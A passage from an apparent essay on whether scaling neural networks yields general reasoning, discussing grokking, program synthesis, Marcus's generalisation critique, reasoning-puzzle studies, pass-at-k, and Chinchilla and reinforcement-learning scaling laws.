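3. It scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over its values of *k*. For the right answer every cosine is 1. For wrong answers the cosines point in different directions and largely cancel.

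Several values of *k* are useful because one circle separates neighbouring answers badly. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With *k* = 30 it scores about −0.1, and when several such scores are added, the correct answer has a clearly higher total than the others. Researchers checked that the network uses these parts by removing them and observing the effect on its answers.

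Memorising and calculating both gave almost no training error, so the error can't explain why the network switched from one to the other. In this case the explanation is weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient counteracts it. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights overall than using one method that covers them all. The method formed gradually during training, and accuracy jumped as the network lost its memorised answers. In the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, too, networks made steady progress that didn't show in their accuracy until it suddenly improved.

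This result bears, on a small scale, on Skalse's worry that a network might predict well using many shallow rules and never find the general one. With extra training on the same data, a network that had memorised its examples learned to calculate the answers, much as the scaling argument would suggest. But the extra compute worked together with weight decay, a penalty that people had added, and nobody has shown that weight decay plays the same part in general.

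### Training on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to teach networks to predict the output of any program, rather than a single rule like clock arithmetic. They generated random programs, ran each one, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of its output. In theory, a network with unlimited capacity and data, and a training method that finds the best weights, would predict as Solomonoff induction does, because short programs appear in the data more often than long ones.

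The programs were written in a language with seven instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, loop, and print. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five network designs in three sizes each. The transformers ranged from two layers of width 16 to six layers of width 256. Every network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, so the larger ones saw as much data as the smaller ones but used more compute.

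They also trained networks on two easier sources. One was a family of random processes in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. A computer can run an ideal predictor for these processes, which gave an exact standard for judging the networks. The other was a set of 15 tasks such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting.

Larger networks generally predicted better on all three sources. On the random processes, the largest transformer matched the ideal predictor, which averages over every possible process in the family, although nobody had programmed this averaging into the network. On the program outputs, all the networks beat a benchmark that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from the length of the program behind each sequence and describe as loose. Errors grew with program length, as Solomonoff's theory would suggest.

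But when the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, the transformers' predictions deteriorated soon after the length they had trained on, and their errors were often ten times those of other designs. Making the transformers larger did not help. LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, did best. A predictor that had found the program behind a sequence could have kept running it, so at least some of what the transformers learned was tied to the training length.

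Transfer was also modest. Transformers trained only on program outputs became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks. One reason may be that only about one in 5,000 random programs printed anything other than a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model to those programs and used it to generate new ones, which made such outputs 137 times as common. In the units of Levin search, that is about seven bits of guidance. The model could still generate every program, so the learner would remain universal in theory. The researchers hadn't yet retrained the networks on the new data, so the effect on prediction is unknown.

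They note that large language models have an advantage here because people wrote their training text, so it resembles the tasks people care about. Chess, for example, is common in human text, but a chess program is only one of many extremely unlikely strings in data from a universal source.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

Many researchers at AI companies, and many who study the inner workings of networks, conclude from results like these that deep learning in general works because it is a practical form of program synthesis. By this they mean that training combines small, reusable parts into a simple program that explains the data, whereas in computer science the term usually means software that generates code from a specification. A rougher version of this view is that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction with a feasible amount of compute. Simple solutions occupy far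 more of the space of possible weights, just as more 100-bit strings begin with a given short program than with a given long one, so a method that only looks for a good fit will tend to find a simple solution.

The thesis would explain why a network can memorise random labels yet learn a general rule from real ones. Real labels have a short explanation, which training favours, while random labels have none, so the network has to store them individually. The thesis would also explain why networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations when they learn the same task. There is also direct evidence beyond arithmetic. In 2020, Olah and colleagues traced connections inside InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found a dog-head detector that draws on detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. They also found edge detectors that the network uses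 to recognise many objects.

Defenders of the thesis acknowledge two remaining gaps. First, nobody has precisely defined which program a network contains. A program is made of separate steps, but weights vary continuously, so they can change smoothly from implementing one program to implementing another with no clear line where the program changes. Second, Solomonoff induction has no efficient implementation, and it is unclear why small downhill steps in training should succeed where every explicit search fails. One conjecture is that programs with shared parts lie close together in the space of weights, so training can extend a simple program into a more complex one. This would be Moravec's design by stages, with the network's geometry providing the stages.

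Critics object that training doesn't search over programs of different lengths. A network is one arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed before training starts, and gradient descent only adjusts the numbers in it. On this view, theories about short and long programs don't apply, and researchers should study real networks directly. Defenders answer that the theory also works for programs of fixed size. For example, the 100-bit strings above all have the same length, and the short programs still dominate.

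That answer shows that the analogy is possible, but not that it holds for networks. The comment on open problems identifies two missing steps. The first is to show that picking circuits at random, up to a certain size, favours simple functions as a preference for small circuits does. This might be true only up to some size. The second is to show that random weights behave like randomly chosen circuits. Another difficulty is that a short program may need a huge circuit, because the program can run for a long time and the circuit can't.

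The comment also offers a possible counterexample. If a network becomes infinitely wide under one common way of setting its starting weights, its predictions on yes/no functions seem to reduce to something like fitting a polynomial. Such a network doesn't learn intermediate results that it can build on, and probably generalises poorly. The comment describes the calculation behind this as loose. If it is right, making a network larger can remove the ability that the program-synthesis thesis relies on, unless people also choose the starting weights well.

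### From small networks to large ones

Small experiments can establish what is possible. The clock network is an example of gradient descent finding an algorithm that nobody gave it, and Mingard and colleagues showed that a weaker simplicity bias can ruin generalisation even when the training error is zero. The main weakness of these experiments as evidence about general intelligence is that the programs involved are small. Any function of seven bits fits in a list of 128 bits, whereas Turing guessed that a conversational program would need about a billion. The experiments also test how a network chooses among solutions that fit, but the sceptic's argument is about finding a long program in the first place.

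The small networks also trained on a large share of all possible inputs, half in one case and 30% in the other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so a language model trains on almost none of them. Its success on new text depends much more on the structure of language and on whatever biases the model has.

Researchers have found recognisable mechanisms in large language models, such as circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, but these explain only a small part of what the models do. Defenders of the thesis say the tools may be inadequate. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor running video games and failed to recover how it worked, although it was certainly running programs. Their result is a good reason not to treat messy weights as evidence against the thesis. But since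 failing to find a program then can't count against the thesis, it also needs tests of behaviour.

Zenil and colleagues gave 26 language models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, streams of digits from a known class of 177,591 small programs. They compared the models' predictions with those of a simple code that only tracks how often each digit has appeared. A predictor that averages over many methods and gives this code a tenth of its weight falls at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it, however long the stream. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three best levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as they would if they gave the code a smaller weight, while others kept falling further behind.

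Zenil and colleagues conclude that the models are lossy compressors of their training data, and that more compute improves the fit to that data but can't turn the training objective into Solomonoff's method. They allow that a model may still learn algorithms internally. Their results are good evidence against the literal claim that today's language models perform Solomonoff induction, but weaker evidence against the claim that training finds programs. The models had learned from human text, not from program outputs. Some of their error came from giving probability to symbols that the programs never print, such as words after a string of digits, which are common in ordinary text. Many of the models also stored their weights at reduced precision, which can make predictions worse.

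The training objective doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Grau-Moya and colleagues used the same kind of next-symbol loss, and their largest transformer predicted the random processes as well as the ideal average over all of them. Their networks had trained on samples from exactly that family of processes, so the data determined which processes to average over and how much weight to give each. A language model gets this information from text that people have written.

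## Experiments on tasks unlike the training data

If training data determine so much of what a network learns, it may fail on tasks unlike those data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their examples but have serious trouble beyond it. *No shortcuts to knowledge*, an essay on the scaling hypothesis, goes further, arguing that a system that learns by writing programs can generalise in ways that deep learning can't, however large the network. If so, more compute only helps a network interpolate between its examples and never produces a new program.

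### Marcus's argument

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) defines precisely when an input lies beyond a network's training. Suppose every input is a list of features, each either 0 or 1. An input is inside the training space if the value of each feature occurred for that feature somewhere in training, even if those values never occurred together, and outside it otherwise. The training space can be far larger than the training set. For example, the strings 0000000000 and 1111111111 contain both values of all ten digits, so a network trained on just those two has a training space of all 1,024 ten-digit strings.

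Skalse's example of copying a binary number is close to an experiment that Marcus ran. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs learned to copy ten-digit binary numbers when it was trained on all 1,024 of them. A network trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, output nine 1s and a 0 when given ten 1s. Extra neurons, extra layers and a different learning rate made no difference. Adults who see a few such examples nearly always copy the last digit too.

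The cause is in the training rule:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the unit that the weight comes from.

If the last input is always 0, the weights that lead out of it never change. The error signal for the weights into an output depends only on that output's own target, so learning to copy nine digits doesn't help the network copy the tenth. Earlier training on odd numbers didn't help either. Marcus trained a network to copy both odd and even numbers and then to reverse the even ones, but it still couldn't reverse the odd ones.

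People seem to do better with very little data. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) describes an experiment in which seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga". When they heard entirely new syllables, they paid attention for longer if the pattern had changed, as in "wo fe fe". Marcus takes this as evidence that the mind has variables, which can hold any item, and operations that work on whatever a variable holds.

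He doesn't claim that networks can't have these too. A network that represents a number by the activity of a single neuron, with a weight of 1 to the output, copies every number. The strongest form of the argument is about learning. With the usual ways of encoding inputs, many settings of the weights fit the examples, and nothing in standard training favours the one that implements the general rule, even if more examples of the same kind are added.

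### Elman's reply and what transformers change

Jeff Elman, who designed one of the networks that Marcus criticised, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He distinguishes new features from familiar items in new roles. He thinks failure on new features is harmless, because animals fail in the same way. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes don't develop the neurons that detect them. The infants had also heard plenty of speech before the experiment, so the new syllables contained sounds they knew.

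To test whether a network could handle familiar words in new roles, Elman trained one to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. The word "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb in the 1,000 training sentences. After 5,000 training steps, the network still assigned "boy" a low probability of following "the girl talks to". After 10,000, it predicted "boy" as a possible object. By then, its internal representation of "boy" had come to resemble those of "girl" and "Sue", which appeared in many of the same contexts.

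Marcus had already described a similar success and called it the right prediction for the wrong reason. His network had learned that John and Bill love both Mary and Susan, and it predicted either name after "John blickets". But when he trained it further on "John blickets Susan", it predicted "Mary" less strongly, whereas a person would expect "Mary" more or just as much as before.

The 1998 proof applies to networks that adjust each connection separately. It only partly applies to transformers, because they use the same weights at every position and attention can copy a token from earlier in the text. A language model usually receives a new word such as "blicket" as a few familiar pieces, so the word often lies inside the training space as Marcus defines it. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accepts that networks handle new kinds of data somewhat better than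 they did in 1998, but he still considers handling such data the core problem. In *Breaking news*, he adds that current models aren't literally lookup tables.

A network would refute the broader claim if it trained on a known set of cases and then reliably applied the rule to cases outside that set, such as longer numbers, without having been given the rule. The clock-arithmetic network doesn't qualify, because its training pairs almost certainly included all 113 numbers, but it did find an algorithm that nobody had supplied. So even if Marcus is right about where networks fail, they can still find new programs when the training space is large enough to reward finding one.

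### Multiplication beyond the training sizes

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two adjacent ones. They drew each calculation as a graph of small steps to see where a model went wrong.

Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million products. The model was nearly perfect on new pairs of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on other sizes. The result was the same when the training examples spelled out every step of the calculation. Because general ability had appeared late in training on clock arithmetic, the researchers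 continued training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, but it did not appear for multiplication.

Some of the correct answers came from shortcuts. For instance, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get that digit right without doing the full multiplication. The models also did better on problems whose partial calculations had appeared more often in training. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly match problems to pieces of calculations they have already seen.

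These results are good evidence that GPT-3 didn't learn a general method of multiplication, even when people wrote out the steps. They are weaker evidence about scale, because the researchers fine-tuned only one model and say that limits on their budget and access kept them from going further. The results also don't show that transformers in general must fail, since theorists have proved that transformers can learn some synthetic tasks from short examples and then solve longer ones.

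Dziri and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect failure on long calculations. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the errors are independent, and a wrong step almost never leads back to a right answer, the chance of finishing *n* steps correctly is about (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this chance is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

The formula is correct, but scale could still help by lowering the error rate. If the error rate falls to 0.01%, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises to 90%. A model with a tenth of the error rate can handle about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. The formula also assumes that mistakes are permanent, but a model that checks its work can correct some of them. Dziri and colleagues themselves suggest adding methods that revise a model's answers.

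### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported a similar failure in models trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The researchers, at Apple, tested the models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

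The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding model without long reasoning. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer and took 25 samples for each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones both kinds scored zero. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which they scored zero, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

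Two further findings fit the interpolation objection. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people under rules about who may be left with whom. It failed the three-pair version, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing examples are rarer on the web. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, called their paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" and said it echoed his own argument about training data.

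### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, identified a clear error in the River Crossing test. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple researchers counted every failure on those puzzles against the models. In another puzzle, Blocks World, they asked for a solution with the fewest moves, which is NP-hard to find, although they accepted any valid solution.

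Lawsen also argued that the models were constrained by a limit on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. This can't directly explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,500 to 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models stopped before they had to, citing one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

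When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, they got it right nearly every time, though Lawsen admits to having run too few trials for reliable statistics. So a model that fails to list thousands of moves may still have the algorithm. But the result is weak evidence about whether models can find new programs, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

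Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

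When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the setup on which Claude had failed. Claude's failure therefore reflected a weakness that a different network of the same general type didn't share.

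Part of the "collapse" may also come from the scoring. By the formula for accumulated errors, a model that makes each Tower of Hanoi move correctly 99.73% of the time would solve about 71% of puzzles with seven disks, 50% with eight, 25% with nine and 6% with ten, with no change in its skill at a single move. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks even though it made more than 100 correct moves with ten, and a constant error rate wouldn't explain why models think less about harder puzzles.

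### Chains of thought under controlled shifts

Nobody outside Anthropic and Google knows exactly what Claude and Gemini were trained on, so it's hard to tell whether a puzzle is new to them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, where the researchers controlled all the training data. They then changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the question. Chain-of-thought reasoning worked on problems like those in training but became unreliable as the test problems grew less similar. The researchers conclude that a model's chain of thought approximates the reasoning it saw in training, and that how well it works depends on how far a question is from that data.

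The experiment supports Marcus more directly than Apple's does, because the researchers know which problems were new. But a model trained only on artificial tasks has no other experience to draw on, so Elman's point about infants applies again. A change of format that is new to such a model might be familiar to one trained on much of the web. Larger and more varied training data could therefore make a system more capable by turning new cases into familiar ones, without making it better at going beyond its data. That limitation would matter for problems that no person has solved, though not for many practical purposes.

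### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is the most obvious way for a model to get beyond human text, because it learns from its own attempts. Sceptics argue that this training only makes the model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally. Researchers test this with pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, pass-at-k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

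In practice *p* is unknown, so researchers have the model make *n* attempts, count the successes and work out how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include at least one success. Suppose one of five attempts is correct. There are ten ways to choose two attempts out of five, and four of those pairs include the correct one, so the estimated pass-at-2 is 40%.

A made-up test with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Afterwards, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second only 0.1% of the time. The average scores are:

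| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

In this example, the trained model looks far better when given one attempt but far worse when given 100, because training made one solution reliable and almost eliminated the other.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass-at-k to question whether reinforcement learning produces new patterns of reasoning. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the scores of models with and without this training converge as the number of attempts grows. One would expect this if training mostly concentrates a model on solutions it could already reach.

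Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning and non-reasoning models performed about equally on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, when both were given the same total number of tokens. Under this budget, a model that writes shorter answers gets more attempts. But the reasoning models did better on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems. This may be because harder problems reveal a real advantage, or because the older problems were in the training data. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which is evidence against the newer set being harder.

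The puzzles are less likely than the maths tests to have leaked into the training data. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models kept an advantage even when the non-reasoning models had the same token budget. This suggests that the convergence on maths tests isn't a general rule. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two versions of Claude are one model with different settings. It mainly measures the value of a long chain of thought.

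*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, where the model gets problems in a planned order of difficulty. To see why the order could matter, suppose a problem has three parts and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It then solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so training almost never has a success to reinforce. If the model first practises problems that need only the first part until it solves them reliably, then does the same with problems that need two parts, it starts every stage with about a 1% chance of success, which is enough to learn from. Longer training could have the same effect without a planned order if the problems happen to range from easy to hard.

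This is again Moravec's design by stages, with a checker to judge each stage. The model does the searching, but someone has to supply problems of suitable difficulty or a program that selects them. For parity, there may be no suitable sequence of problems unless someone constructs it from the answer.

Much of the dispute is about what it means to say that the base model "could already do" a task. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write any correct solution, as would random typing. Whether it could already solve a problem is therefore a meaningful question only for a stated number of attempts. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a trillion to one in two, it reduces the search by about 39 bits, and it seems odd to say that the base model already had the ability.

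A model given many attempts can also succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 63% of the time. A convincing test needs newly written problems with answers too long to guess, and the base model has to fail them a great many times. Even 1,000 failures in a row on a problem only show, with 95% confidence, that the model's chance of solving it is below about 0.3% per attempt.

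### Whether the model, the format or the task failed

The puzzle dispute shows that a low score can have several causes. Models failed River Crossing with six pairs because the puzzle had no solution. In the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, the answer format matters, since models that would struggle to list all 32,767 moves can write a program that produces them. Gemini's failure with eight disks was probably due to the model itself, because it was giving only a few moves at a time. Experimenters can separate these causes by checking that every problem has a solution, asking for the answer in more than one form, and scoring individual steps as well as the final result.

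A correct answer does not show that a model used a correct method. In one of Dziri and colleagues' tests, a model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, using problems absent from its fine-tuning data. Of its correct final answers, 82.3% followed at least one mistake in the written steps. The model had probably memorised some of the products in pretraining, so its final score overstated how well its method worked.

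One network that clearly finds a general rule refutes the claim that no network can, but a failure shows only what one model did after one course of training. The studies that found these failures in language models date from 2023 to 2025. A failure counts against scaling in general only if there is reason to expect it to persist as networks grow, such as the training rule in Marcus's copying experiment, or if it has been measured in networks of several sizes trained on the same data. Grau-Moya and colleagues made such measurements in their tests on longer sequences, where larger transformers did no better than small ones.

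## What measured scaling curves show

Scaling laws are formulas that estimate how the performance of neural networks changes as they grow. Researchers train many networks of different sizes, fit a formula to their measured performance, and use it to predict how well networks they have not yet trained will perform.

### How researchers measure a scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, training data and training compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's width and depth made little difference. They advised using most of any extra compute to train a larger model, so that with ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

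Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment they set nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes on each. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has read enough text. The loss therefore has a lowest point at some intermediate size, which is the best size for that budget. They also fitted one formula to the final losses from their experiments:

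*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss, averaged over all tokens. It uses natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss due to limited training on a limited sample of text.
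- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants chosen to fit the measurements.

The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens need a hundred times the compute. The formula then gives:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
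| Floor, *E* | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The hundredfold increase halves the part of the loss that training can still remove, from about 0.25 to 0.12. It raises the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the correct next token from 14.4% to 16.3%, compared with 18.5% for an ideal predictor. Another hundredfold increase would halve the removable loss again.

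The first column describes Chinchilla, a real model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their predictions. Its compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of their nine experimental budgets. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, had the same compute budget as Chinchilla, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, including a gain of more than 7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

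This is good evidence for the weak scaling claim, because the prediction came before the model. It also shows guidance improving a model at constant compute, since people had changed how they divided the budget. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for reducing the size of training steps over time) for runs of every length. This made short runs look worse than necessary, which made extra data look less useful.

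The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text than this, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

### A correction, and the trouble with extrapolation

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed about 600,000 training runs. Their constants also implied 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20. One of the original authors confirmed that the fitting software had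 stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit even worse.

With the corrected constants, the loss in the example falls from 1.97 to 1.89. The advice to increase model size and data equally still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found it robust too.

The floor is much less certain. The corrected value of *E* is 1.817, slightly above the loss of 1.814 that the published constants predict for the larger model. The published fit therefore predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute would produce a loss that is impossible under the corrected fit, though both fits come from the same experiments. The floor also depends on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on another collection of web pages and got a floor of about 1.87. Nobody can therefore use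 *E* to work out how far a model is from general intelligence.

Predictions also get worse the further they extend beyond the runs used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute grows. In *Skaling* (2026), the formula's error on one dataset is about three times as large for the most distant predictions as for models within the fitted range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls a scaling law a local empirical model because experiments in different ranges can have different slopes.

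### Why loss does not tell which abilities appear

The loss averages over all tokens, most of which don't require difficult reasoning. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a hard step of reasoning, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct token in those places from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, less than a twentieth of the drop in the worked example. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the average by the same amount. Two models with equal loss can therefore have different abilities, so a forecast of a new model's loss doesn't determine what it will be able to do.

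*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper argues that such abilities cannot be predicted just by extrapolating the performance of smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them.

In a 2023 reply, Schaeffer and colleagues traced such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and its errors are independent. If that probability rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Counting only perfect answers makes this steady improvement look like a sudden new ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report that Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in vision networks by choosing an all-or-nothing metric.

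The reply explains the shape of many curves but helps less with forecasting. A person who needs a correct sum has little use for eight correct digits out of ten, so the jump in usefulness is real. Predicting that jump requires knowing beforehand which smooth quantity to measure. In arithmetic it is the number of correct digits, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for something like finding a new proof.

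More recent work suggests that benchmark scores rise in an orderly way, at least in hindsight. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with a single capability number for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (not compute), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. If *a* is 1, a model scores 5% when its capability is three units below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and 95% when its capability is three units above. As capability grows steadily, scores therefore stay near zero, rise rapidly, and then level off near 100%. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this formula explained about 81% of the variation.

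But the curve works worst where forecasts would matter most, in predicting when models will first manage a task that none can do yet. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores contain little information about where the steep part of the curve begins. Ho, Denain and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

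Success rates in reinforcement learning can't follow a power law indefinitely, because they can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the success rate after training with compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting rate, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* controls how steep the rise is. A hypothetical model might start at 20%, have a ceiling of 60%, and reach the halfway point after 10,000 hours on one graphics processor. If *B* is 1, its success rate is 40% at that point, 56% after 100,000 hours and 59.6% after a million, so the last 900,000 hours add less than four percentage points.

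The study used more than 400,000 processor-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Some choices of method changed the ceiling, and others mainly changed how quickly a model approached it. Model size mattered most. A much larger model matched the performance of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, then surpassed it. A ceiling therefore applies to one combination of model, method and problems, and doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general is about to stop working. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so these curves don't measure how well the gains transfer to other tasks.

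It is hard to find the ceiling before reaching it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. Several groups therefore fit a simpler law in which the success rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. This law and the S-curve both fit the measured range with an average *R*² above 0.99 (over 99% of the variation). Beyond that range, the S-curve flattens, while the simpler law eventually predicts impossible success rates above 100%. Forecasts up to twice the measured compute were highly reliable in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. That is a much smaller increase than the hundredfold steps people discuss for pretraining.

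The shift towards reinforcement learning followed doubts about pretraining. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead and that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people. The scaling law predicts small reductions in loss from large increases in compute, so disappointment alone doesn't show that the law had failed.

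The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from later training. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and o3 scores 2.51, so the gain from GPT-4o to o3 is more than twice the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. This comparison is suggestive, but attributing o3's gain to later training relies on an outside firm's account of what OpenAI did.

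Reinforcement learning also depended on pretraining on human text, which supplied much of its guidance. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

### What longer thinking costs

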